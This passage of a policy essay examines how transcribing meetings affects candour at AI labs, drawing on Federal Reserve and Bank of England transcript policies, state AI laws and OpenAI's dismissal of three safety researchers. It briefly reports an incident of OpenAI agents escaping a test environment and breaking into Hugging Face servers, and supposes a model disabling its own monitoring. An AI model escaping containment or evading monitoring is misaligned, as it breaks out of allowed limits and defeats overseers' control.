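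People may get used to being recorded. *Advancing methodological guidance for audio- and video-based observational studies of communication* reports that, in its authors' experience, nurses and patients usually return to normal conversation within minutes. In *Analysis of Participant Reactivity in Dyads Performing a Videotaped Conflict-Management Task* (Semeniuk and Riesch, 2011), five parent-child pairs said in interviews that talking on camera felt unnatural at first and natural by the end. *Capturing Workplace Gossip as Dynamic Conversational Events* analyses gossip recorded in openly filmed meetings of eight German nursing teams.

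People who have grown used to being recorded may still guard their most sensitive remarks, though. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes how a patient and his wife began talking quietly when their doctor left the room, until she glanced at the camera and signalled to him to hush. Participants in these studies also had little reason to expect the footage to affect their jobs. Employees have less assurance of that, and 47% of the notetaker users in Fellow's survey said a tool had recorded or shared something they did not intend it to capture. An incident like that would probably make a team conscious of its notetaker again.

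## How recording bears on AI labs and AI policy bodies

AI labs make some of the software that transcribes other people's meetings, but they have published very little about how they record their own. OpenAI, for instance, added a recording mode to ChatGPT in June 2025 that transcribes and summarises what people say. Its staff probably use it for some meetings, but the company does not appear to have said whether they use it when discussing unreleased models or deciding whether to release one. The other leading labs seem no more open.

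### What labs and public bodies have disclosed

Labs have said more about their safety documents than about their safety conversations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for written reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. These go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders. A later reader could learn the test results from these reports, but probably not that an evaluator had doubted a number and an engineer had answered her.

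In October 2026, ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that US authorities had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The charge suggests that a lab's conversations are worth stealing, and someone who gained access to an archive of meeting transcripts could steal them without hiding a device. It is not evidence of whether or how OpenAI records its own meetings.

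Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, seems to have said publicly whether it transcribes its meetings with labs. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose engineers built a transcription tool called Minute and tested it with local councils. The American one is part of NIST, a standards agency. Freedom of information laws cover both institutes. Committees of outsiders that formally advise the US government usually have to keep detailed minutes of who attended and what they discussed, but they don't have to keep a verbatim transcript.

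Standards bodies vary widely in how much of their deliberation they make public. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has a working group on how websites can tell AI companies not to use their content, posts recordings of its sessions online and keeps public archives of its mailing lists. Participants also hold informal side meetings, which need not leave any record. ISO, whose committee on AI writes international standards, restricts its committees' working documents to members. Neither example shows how often participants use their own AI notetakers.

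Outsiders cannot tell whether any lab transcribes its release meetings, how long it keeps the transcripts, whether managers can search them or whether employees may ask for transcription to be turned off. Nobody has reported a lab using a meeting transcript in a performance review or to discipline someone, but such a case might never become public. Lab staff probably transcribe many ordinary calls and fewer of the most sensitive ones, though this is a guess that assumes labs resemble other technology companies.

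### The dismissals at OpenAI

People at AI labs can have strong reasons to hold back even when nobody is recording. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

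OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

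According to press reports, OpenAI set out to find who had leaked the design of its new model, Astra, after the news site The Information published an article about it in September. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI reportedly found that the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

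The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute the company's account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they deny being the source of the leak and say they worked within the norms of the time. Korbak wrote on social media that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning visible to humans. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

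Wang, by contrast, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says that she had access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues fear the dismissals are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", mainly by creating uncertainty. If conduct that seemed normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

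Colleagues could go quiet even if OpenAI's account is correct. A company can enforce a legitimate confidentiality rule in a way that frightens people who never broke it, especially if it does not explain what the rule was. But the evidence that colleagues did go quiet is thin, because it comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and could no longer enter the office they were describing. OpenAI's staff had also been quite willing to take a public position. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Nobody has published a survey showing whether they became more reluctant in October.

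Neither side has suggested that transcribed meetings played a part in the dismissals, so the dismissals are not evidence about recording. They do show how strong the pressures on candour at a lab may be even without transcripts. Recording could add to those pressures where rules are unclear, because employees who do not know what counts as a breach cannot tell which of their remarks might later look like one.

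Candour is also of little use if nobody acts on it. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Constantin reports that their letter, citing The New York Times, says two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left those warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

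### The journal in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders is the best example of a lab's internal communications becoming public. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. The case revealed emails, text messages, meeting notes and Brockman's personal journal, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

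In 2017, Brockman wrote in the journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer questioned him about the entry in court in May 2026, after Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman also had to defend private reservations about turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company. He testified that he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

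One journal entry shows how tentative reasoning can mislead when quoted out of context. According to The Next Web, Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie" in his journal, and the judge cited such entries when she let the case continue. But the passage in the court record was conditional, and said it would have been a lie if he and his colleagues professed commitment to the nonprofit and then became a for-profit three months later. Brockman seems to have been working out what he could honestly say. Musk's side could still present the entry as evidence of dishonesty, much as an opposing lawyer could quote the evaluator's "I'm not sure I believe that number" without the engineer's reply.

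Rules that keep evidence from a jury do not necessarily keep it private. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested he drop his claims against individuals, Musk threatened that Brockman and Altman would become "the most hated men in America". The judge ruled that jurors could not see the exchange, but it became public through a court filing, The Next Web reports.

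OpenAI won, but the public had already read the journal by then. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

A lab employee could reasonably conclude that discovery can reach a meeting transcript if it can reach a diary. But the people whose words were disclosed had chosen to write most of them down, unlike speakers in a transcribed meeting. A transcript might sometimes help the speaker. If someone had recorded the founders' conversations in 2017, the jury could have heard whether anyone made Musk a promise, instead of relying on what Brockman and the others remembered.

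### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three laws cover companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their main duties fall on large developers, which in California and New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by losing control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did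 not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The sabotage at the hypothetical release meeting happened in a safety test, so it would probably not count, but the same behaviour during ordinary work inside the lab might.

New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Deadlines like these make it important to know when a company learned of an incident, and a transcript records the minute someone first mentioned it. Suppose an engineer says on 1 March, "I think the model switched off its own monitoring," and the lab confirms this on 20 March and reports it to California on 25 March. The report is on time if discovery means confirmation, but nine days late if it means the engineer's remark. A lab's lawyers might respond by asking staff to speculate less on recorded calls, which would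 be an unfortunate effect of a law meant to bring incidents to light. This is only a possibility, since no public case has tested it.

The laws also create a need for more ordinary records. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

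An auditor checking whether a lab followed its framework would want to see test results, the date of each decision, the name of whoever made it and any objections. A short decision memo could contain all of this and would be quicker to audit than a transcript of hours of talk. A transcript would add useful evidence of how seriously people took the framework, such as a manager calling a required test a formality. But managers who expected an audit would learn not to make such remarks.

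SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report certain concerns, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done about the concern. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers to public health or safety.

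A remark in a meeting could qualify as a report to a superior, and a transcript would help prove the employee made it. But the evaluator's doubt about crashed runs would probably not qualify, because she suspects a scoring error and does not yet have grounds to believe there is a substantial danger. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, so an employee who shares a concern with one may have to rely on other laws or her company's own rules.

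### Early technical discussions

There seem to be no published studies of candour in recorded meetings at AI labs or government AI institutes. Any prediction about a particular kind of meeting therefore has to be inferred from other settings, and some of these inferences are much weaker than others.

In an early technical discussion, a few researchers might argue about why a model behaves oddly, weeks before anyone has to make a decision. The readers of a transcript would mostly be colleagues, managers and the AI assistants that search on their behalf. Security staff might also read it to trace a leak.

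Recording would probably lead people to offer fewer half-formed ideas. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee asked fewer questions once they knew about the transcripts of their meetings. Their contributions improved most when they had time to prepare, but researchers still puzzling over a strange result have nothing to prepare, so recording would probably help them less. Newcomers would probably hold back most, as they did at the Fed.

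The evidence that recording would make people at AI labs and policy bodies less candid is suggestive at best, because the Federal Reserve members whose meetings were recorded had a public audience in mind. Most of the London medical students who reasoned aloud on camera said that being filmed made no difference to them. A small team that trusts its manager and transcribes every call might soon stop thinking about the recording.

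The lab usually loses little by not recording these discussions, since the code, experiment logs and written results survive. A colleague who missed the call can ask someone what happened, and people who need captions can have them without a saved transcript. The main loss is an early warning that nobody writes down. If an employee says in March that monitoring is inadequate and something goes wrong in July, she may struggle to prove that she said it.

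### Release decisions

Many people could have reason to read the transcript of a meeting where an AI lab decides whether to release a model. Executives and absent colleagues might read it the same day. If the model later causes harm, internal investigators, a plaintiff's lawyers and a state attorney general might ask for it, and from 2028 an independent auditor in Illinois could too.

The evidence suggests that recording would lead people presenting test results to prepare better, as the Fed's newcomers did for the economic round. But it also suggests that they would object less in the discussion that follows and stick more firmly to whatever they said first. At a lab where releases go ahead by default, both changes in the discussion could lead to a flawed model being released.

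Even a small drop in objections could matter. Suppose ten out of a hundred release reviews involve a serious flaw that only one person suspects. If that person speaks up 80% of the time without recording and 70% of the time with it, the lab misses three flaws instead of two. To make up for this, recording would have to help the lab catch one more flaw some other way, perhaps through better preparation. Researchers would need to study a great many meetings to detect an effect this small.

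Recording may also restrain people who want to launch regardless of the results, as the model by Iaryczower and colleagues suggests. A lab's managers often have a commercial reason to prefer release. An executive might tell two worried employees in private that tests must move fast to meet a launch date. He might be more reluctant to say so on a transcript that a court could read. But he could instead say it in an unrecorded pre-meeting, which would leave the evaluator facing a decision the executive had already made.

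The evidence is strongest for release meetings because they resemble interest-rate meetings. In both, experts with different information meet repeatedly, hear prepared presentations and make a decision that outsiders may judge. The evidence is still only moderate, because the Fed's publication delay, job security and readers differ so much from a lab's.

If a lab keeps no record of a meeting, nobody can later establish who objected, what answer they got or who chose to go ahead. Good minutes would preserve most of that. A verbatim transcript also preserves the exact wording and makes it harder for the minute-taker to leave out an awkward objection.

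### Board and oversight meetings

The usual readers of a board transcript would be the directors, the company secretary and the company's lawyers. Shareholders might also obtain it in a lawsuit, as happened at Empery Digital. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes before they sue.

Recording would probably make a lab's directors more formal and lead them to move some disagreements to private calls. The Fed's governors voiced dissent much less often after they learned of the transcripts, and lab directors resemble them in some ways, since both tend to be prominent people with reputations to protect. But governors work together full-time and have large staffs, while many directors meet a few times a year and rely on what executives tell them. The direct evidence about boards is weak, consisting mostly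 of anecdotes and lawyers' advice.

That reliance on executives is also the best reason for an exact record. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days. When directors think an executive has misled them, edited minutes may not show exactly what he said, particularly if the company's lawyer drafted the minutes. A transcript could support the directors' account or clear the executive. For a board that mainly needs to check what managers tell it, this might outweigh some loss of spontaneity.

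Recording is especially risky for an oversight body that collects concerns from employees. Someone telling a lab's safety committee that her manager ignored a problem would probably say less if she thought he could read the transcript. Studies of workplace monitoring support that expectation better than any evidence from boards does. Without a record, however, the committee could later deny that she had warned it.

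### Talks with outside evaluators and governments

When a lab talks to an outside evaluator or a government institute, each side can keep its own transcript, and neither controls how long the other keeps its copy. Anyone can request a government institute's transcript under freedom of information laws. Exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would often protect it, but the lab would have to trust officials to apply them. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to California from the state's public records law, but that exemption would not automatically cover a transcript of a call with a federal or British institute.

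Lab staff would probably volunteer less on such a call and send more questions to lawyers. Evaluators might also become more careful, because a tentative criticism could reach the lab's executives before anyone had checked it. These predictions have the weakest support of all. Greenspan predicted something similar about the Fed's confidential sources, but no one has shown that it came true. People at AI labs already have reasons for caution unrelated to recording, as Korbak's account of his dismissal suggests.

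Yet these may be the conversations in which an honest employee most needs proof of what she said. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni understood senior people to support his work with other companies. A record of those conversations might have shown who approved what, and whether anyone disclosed something they shouldn't have. A dated email confirming what Balesni was allowed to share would have provided some of the same evidence without capturing sensitive technical details.

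The public also has an interest in what a lab tells its evaluators. If a lab assures METR that it has fixed a monitoring problem and the problem recurs, a record would show whether the assurance was false. Evaluators can preserve much of this in published findings, such as the detailed report on the Hugging Face incident that, according to ABC News, METR released in August. But a report usually leaves out questions the lab declined to answer and requests to soften the wording, unless the evaluator chooses to include them.

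Evaluators may eventually also read transcripts of the labs' internal meetings. In September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. If that included meeting transcripts, an evaluator could search months of discussion for doubts that never reached a safety report. Staff who knew this might choose their words more carefully, and some might raise a doubt on a recorded call so that an outsider would find it.

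## Delayed publication, unrecorded sessions and unnamed speakers

An organisation that wants a record of its meetings without losing candour can delay the record's publication, leave part of each meeting unrecorded, or omit the speakers' names. Central banks have used all three measures for years, and a lab could copy them, mostly by changing its software settings. But there is far more evidence that central banks adopted these measures than that their members spoke more freely as a result.

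### Making readers wait

Delaying publication makes speakers worry less about their reputations. By the time a remark appears, readers have years of other evidence about the speaker, so the remark affects their opinion of her less. They also usually know how events turned out, so they can judge whether she was right instead of whether she sounded competent. The delay also makes it easier for members to change their minds, because outsiders cannot yet compare this month's remarks with last month's.

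Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, found that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan were the only central banks in advanced economies that published transcripts of their interest-rate meetings. Warsh was advising the Bank of England, which began transcribing part of its own meetings after his report.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | Bank of Japan |
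|---|---|---|---|
| Publication lag | About five years | About eight years | Ten years |
| Unrecorded session | No | Yes, the first deliberation | None known |
| Studies of candour before and after | Several | None known | None known |

Nobody has tested different publication delays against each other. The three central banks differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison, and only the Fed has transcripts from a period when members believed that no transcripts would survive. Newcomers at the Fed became more guarded despite the five-year delay, but we can't tell from this whether eight or ten years would have been enough to keep them candid.

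Warsh recommended a lag of five to ten years, based mostly on how long members might need to keep revising their views. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, and financial cycles, the slower rise and fall of credit and asset prices, about thirteen. He reasoned that if transcripts appeared in the middle of a cycle, members might cling to positions they had already taken. But he also wanted members to keep some concern for their reputations, which meant publishing while many of them were still in public service or still cared about their standing.

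The Bank of England chose to publish its meeting transcripts after eight years. At the press conference transcribed in *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014), the governor, Mark Carney, said of the eventual release, "this is about individual reputation". He expected people to read the transcripts to see how each person had performed, as he and others had done with the Fed's transcripts from the financial crisis.

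Most members will have left by the time their transcripts are published. An outside member of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) can serve for at most six years, and the governor's single term lasts eight. The Bank of England published the first transcripts, from March to December 2015, on 11 January 2024, according to its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). The wait was therefore between eight and nearly nine years, and Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, was the only member from 2015 still on the committee. By contrast, a Fed governor who serves a full 14-year term will have some of her own remarks on the public record for more than half of it.

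### Does a lag protect people with long careers ahead?

A junior evaluator may still have 30 years of work left when a lag expires, so she seems to have more to lose from an old transcript than a central banker near retirement, but she will also have built up a record by then. In Holmstrom's model, a piece of evidence carries less weight when employers already know more. Suppose a remark reveals as much about ability as a full year's work. That is surely too much, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Employers have one year's worth of evidence about a newcomer and ten years' worth about her colleague, and they keep observing both.

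| When employers read the remark | Its share of their judgement of the newcomer | Its share of their judgement of the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 50% | 9% |
| After one year | 33% | 8% |
| After five years | 14% | 6% |
| After eight years | 10% | 5% |
| After ten years | 8% | 5% |

On these assumptions, a lag helps the newcomer most, and she gets most of the benefit in the first five years. Even then, she has more than twice as much at stake as her colleague, which fits the finding that newcomers at the Fed reacted more strongly. The lag protects her less if she changes employers, because someone who finds her old remark in a search may know little else about her.

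Delaying publication also helps people less when they warn about unlikely dangers. Warsh advised against transcripts for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for rare events that could damage the financial system. His reasons included that its discussions were full of confidential information about particular banks. He also pointed out that if the committee's members do their job well, most of their worst fears will never come true.

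The evaluator in the release meeting is in a similar position. If she is right that there is a one-in-ten chance of a scoring error, nine times out of ten a reader will eventually learn that she raised a false alarm. A good interest-rate forecaster is more likely to look right in hindsight than someone who was right to ask for a recount. Her "I might be wrong" would show a fair-minded reader that she had judged the odds sensibly, but some people who search for her name won't read that far.

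People who promise to delay publication may have to rely on others to keep that promise. The FOMC published former members' private remarks after 1993 because their successors agreed to it. In October 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reported that Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wanted the Fed to shorten the delay before publishing its transcripts and the Tealbook, the staff's briefing for each meeting. The Bank of England can make a firmer promise than most public bodies because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover its work on monetary policy, as a journalist pointed out to Carney. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such blanket exemption.

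### The Bank of England's unrecorded session

In March 2014 the Bank confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it taped MPC meetings to help it write accurate minutes and deleted the tapes afterwards. The situation closely resembled the Fed's in 1993. LSE's *Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* says the parliamentary committee wanted the Bank to transcribe and publish all its discussions. Carney asked Warsh for advice, and Warsh listened to recordings of meetings and interviewed everyone who had served on the MPC since 2007.

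At the time, the MPC's meetings took place over two days. On the first day, members discussed the state of the economy, interrupting each other, playing devil's advocate and trying out explanations for puzzling data. On the second, each member explained which interest rate they preferred, often from prepared remarks. Warsh described the difference using the distinction between inquiry and advocacy drawn by the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto. People engaged in inquiry share what they know, including facts that count against their own views, and test several options, while people engaged in advocacy select evidence for a position they already hold.

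He recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day and publish transcripts of the second. This would preserve the discipline effect on the second day while avoiding the conformity effect on the first. To make up for the missing recording, he wanted the minutes to set out which explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave to each. He preferred hiring more note-takers to continuing to record the first day. The whole committee would attend the unrecorded session, unlike a pre-meeting between a few insiders.

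The Bank accepted this but also changed its timetable so that it could publish the minutes with the decision. From August 2015, the MPC deliberated on a Thursday, held its main policy discussion the following Monday and voted on the Wednesday. The Bank transcribes the Monday and Wednesday meetings, so only the first of the three stages is unrecorded, and members still have to persuade each other on the record.

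In *The impact of changes to Bank of England meetings*, Charles Goodhart, an economist and former MPC member, thought Warsh had underestimated the harm this might do. He recalled that quite a number of members used to arrive on the second day undecided and, if the chair called on them early, would ask to hear the others before voting. He doubted that people would admit to such uncertainty in a transcript. But he considered the harm fairly small, partly because an eight-year delay is long enough for most members to concentrate on the decision, and partly because MPC members "are rarely shrinking violets".

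In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, publishing only the votes still led some people to mislead their partners in private discussion. Similarly, MPC members who know they will have to defend a position on Monday may start building a case for it on Thursday, even with the recorder off.

### Whether the split worked

The research behind the split is less conclusive than its influence suggests. In *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013), the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey used software to analyse FOMC transcripts from 1976 to 2008 and interviewed many of the participants. Over time, members relied more on set-piece speeches. She thought publication had quite possibly contributed, perhaps by driving real deliberation into pre-meetings. But the timing of the change did not readily fit the 1993 decision, and she concluded that there also seemed to be other causes.

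LSE, her university, says evidence from her work helped Warsh and the Bank resist demands for full transcription. Her book and a meeting with her in September 2014 clearly influenced him. LSE's account shows that the Bank adopted a policy consistent with her research, but it offers no evidence that the policy preserved candid discussion.

Such evidence would be hard to get. The Bank deleted its old tapes, so researchers cannot compare the new transcripts with meetings from before 2015, and they have no recording of the Thursday sessions. There seem to be no published studies yet of candour in the transcripts released since January 2024. A researcher could still count how often members asked questions, admitted they were undecided or changed their position between Monday and Wednesday. If no member ever asked to wait and hear the others, that would support Goodhart's worry, although his recollection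 would be the only evidence of what members did before.

Instead we have the judgement of Warsh, who heard the old meetings and designed the new system. In 2014 he listened to recordings of the first-day discussions and considered them much more robust than the Fed's. Members were arguing freely even though they were being recorded, because they expected the Bank to delete the recordings within weeks. The MPC may therefore have needed protection only from keeping and publishing the record, not from recording itself.

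The MPC had other advantages. Its nine members met in a room of about fifteen people, while the Fed's nineteen participants met with about sixty staff present. Roughly half of MPC meetings before the review had ended with at least one dissenting vote, and the committee had outvoted the governor nine times since 1997. A split session probably helps less on a committee whose members are reluctant to contradict the chair.

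### The argument over the Fed's tapes in 2026

Warsh wants something similar at the Fed. In 2023, before he became chair, he argued in an interview for a book due out in early 2027 that only a final "decision round", in which members explain their votes, should be taped. According to Reuters, he wants "a family fight" in which people argue for a position more strongly than they hold it, so that the group hears the best case for each side. He also regretted that so much of the real argument took place between the chair and individual colleagues before meetings, and would prefer it to happen in a larger group.

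Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and politics, objects that people would distrust a Fed that stopped recording its meetings. She told Reuters that they would ask how it had reached its decisions, and that some might imagine conspiracies. President Trump was seeking more influence over the Fed at the time, so outsiders might wonder whether an unrecorded meeting had discussed the economy or the White House. The Bank of England avoided much of this suspicion because it was starting to publish some transcripts after publishing none, whereas the Fed would be taking away something the public already had.

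Ellen Meade, whose hand-coding of dissents provided some of the first evidence of a chilling effect, is not sure that anything needs fixing. She told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that meetings were wide-ranging when she left the Fed in 2021. People rarely interrupted, but they disagreed in prepared statements and continued the discussion over coffee. She would not shorten the five-year lag. She expects that, to make changes, Warsh would need at least a show of hands from the committee and would have to consult Congress. She also noted that MPC members answer individually to Parliament, whereas the FOMC answers as a body to Congress, which weakens the case for a named record of each member's reasons.

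Copying the Bank's sequence directly could also go wrong. At the Fed, publication seems to have improved the economic round but discouraged questions in the policy round. If the Fed taped only the policy round, it would lose the apparent benefit of the record and keep the apparent harm. Members might argue more freely in an untaped economic round, but they would have to abandon habits they have had for 30 years.

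In June, Warsh announced five task forces, one of them on communications. He expected some initial ideas in the autumn and hoped most of the groups would finish by the end of the year (Derby, 2026, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*). The task forces' members range from academics to chief executives (Halaschak, 2026, *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*). By early December, the communications group did not appear to have published any recommendation about transcripts.

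### Leaving out names

Readers cannot reward or punish a speaker they cannot identify, so a record without names should reduce career concerns even if they see it the next day. It should also weaken the discipline effect, because outsiders cannot credit a member for preparing well. People in the room still know who said what, so leaving out names would not have helped someone like Arthur Schlesinger, who feared his colleagues' reaction.

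The Fed publishes minutes of this kind about three weeks after each meeting, using phrases such as "several participants" and "most participants". In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) compared the minutes with the transcripts, using the language model that Tsang and Yang had trained to detect reservations behind a yes vote. On its scale from zero to one, average disagreement in the transcripts fell from 0.43 before October 1993 to 0.24 afterwards. In the minutes it fell from 0.40 to 0.23. The minutes also became less responsive to disagreement in the meetings. When disagreement in the transcripts rose by 0.10, disagreement in the minutes rose by about 0.055 in the earlier period but only 0.034 in the later one.

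Publication cannot explain all of the fall in disagreement, since both measures had been declining since the early 1980s. The minutes still contained useful information, as adding their disagreement score to a forecasting model with 123 public economic series reduced its errors by about 4%. When members had more reservations than their votes revealed, the economy tended to grow faster than the public data implied. The transcript score did not improve forecasts over the shorter period for which Ortiz and Rodrigo could test it.

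So a summary without names can preserve much of what is worth knowing about a disagreement. The FOMC minutes do not show whether anonymity makes people more candid, because members know that a transcript with their names on it will follow. Skilled staff also write the minutes with great care. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), which used GPT-4 to measure dissent, reports that the minutes closely reflect the transcripts, while the one-page statement released after each meeting contains less dissent. A one-paragraph AI summary is closer in length to the statement.

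The European Central Bank (ECB) has gone further in avoiding names. Since 2015 it has published accounts of its interest-rate meetings, usually after four weeks, without saying who held which view or how anyone voted. Most members of its Governing Council head national central banks, and a named record could expose them to pressure to vote in their own country's interests. This is a good reason for anonymity, but outsiders can't check whether it works. When Warsh wrote his review, the ECB planned to keep its internal minutes closed for 30 years, so historians may be able to compare the first accounts with them in 2045. Anonymity also depends on members keeping their positions private. In June 2024, Robert Holzmann, the head of Austria's central bank, revealed that he had been the only member to oppose a cut in interest rates.

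Many discussions of AI policy take place under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank. It lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it, who that person works for or who else was there. The rule has spread widely since 1927, which suggests that people value it, but there seems to be no study comparing similar meetings with and without it. The rule relies on honour, since the usual penalty for breaking it is not being invited again. It is easier to keep when participants leave with a few handwritten notes than when one of them has a full transcript with names.

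### Choosing settings for AI transcripts

Each of these measures has an equivalent in software. The main choice is which readers to keep out, because a setting that protects the evaluator from her manager may not protect her from a lawyer, and vice versa.

| Setting | Readers it keeps out | Who can still learn what she said | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording of the first session | Everyone who was absent | People in the room | The real argument happens in the recorded session |
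| Summary without names | Readers who do not know the team | Anyone who knows who does what | The named transcript still exists |
| Access only after a delay | Managers and absent colleagues, for now | Later readers, and courts at any time | New leaders shorten the delay |
| Deletion after 30 days | Most later readers | Colleagues and managers that month | Another copy survives |
| No search across meetings | People looking for something else | Anyone who opens the file | An AI assistant still has access |

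A lab could copy the Bank of England by discussing a release on Monday with the recorder off and deciding on Thursday with it on. On Monday, the evaluator could say that some crashed runs might be counted as passes and let the engineer question her. She could then do the recount on Tuesday and have a number to put on the record on Thursday. The days between the meetings may help her as much as not being recorded on Monday. People who need captions on Monday could still use live captions that aren't saved.

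This arrangement fails if she notices the crashes on Wednesday night, or if a deadline forces both sessions into one call. It also lets an executive press for release in private. Minutes of the first session should therefore list the doubts raised and the checks agreed on, but not who raised the doubts. Binder's objection applies here too. A lab that has always recorded its release meetings and stops during a controversy will look as if it is hiding something. It would be more believable if it set the rule before any dispute and told its evaluators and board.

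Leaving names out of a summary works less well at a lab than at the Fed. The Fed's meetings have nineteen participants doing similar jobs, so "one participant" could be almost anyone. In an eleven-person release meeting, "one participant questioned how the script scored crashed runs" would identify the only person who had read the logs. The summary could instead say that the scoring of crashed runs is uncertain and that a recount is due. But if she turned out to be right, she would then get no credit and have no proof that she had raised the problem. Letting people put their names to their objections if they wish would solve part of this, although someone who declined might look less sure of herself.

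Short retention is almost the opposite of a publication lag. The Fed withholds its transcripts for five years and then publishes them, while a lab that deletes transcripts after 30 days lets colleagues read them only until then. The evaluator's manager can read her doubt the next morning, when it matters most, so deletion does little for her most immediate worry. It does protect her from someone searching for old mistakes three years later, provided the lab also deletes summaries, AI memory files and outside copies. But it destroys evidence that might help her, and a litigation hold can override it.

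A lab could combine the two by giving participants a few days to correct the transcript, then locking it for a year. Colleagues who missed the meeting would get a short summary of the decision, open questions and actions. Even a year's wait would cut the weight of a newcomer's remark from half to a third, on the arithmetic above. The decision she was worried about would usually be over by the time the transcript was unlocked, though some investigations into it might not be.

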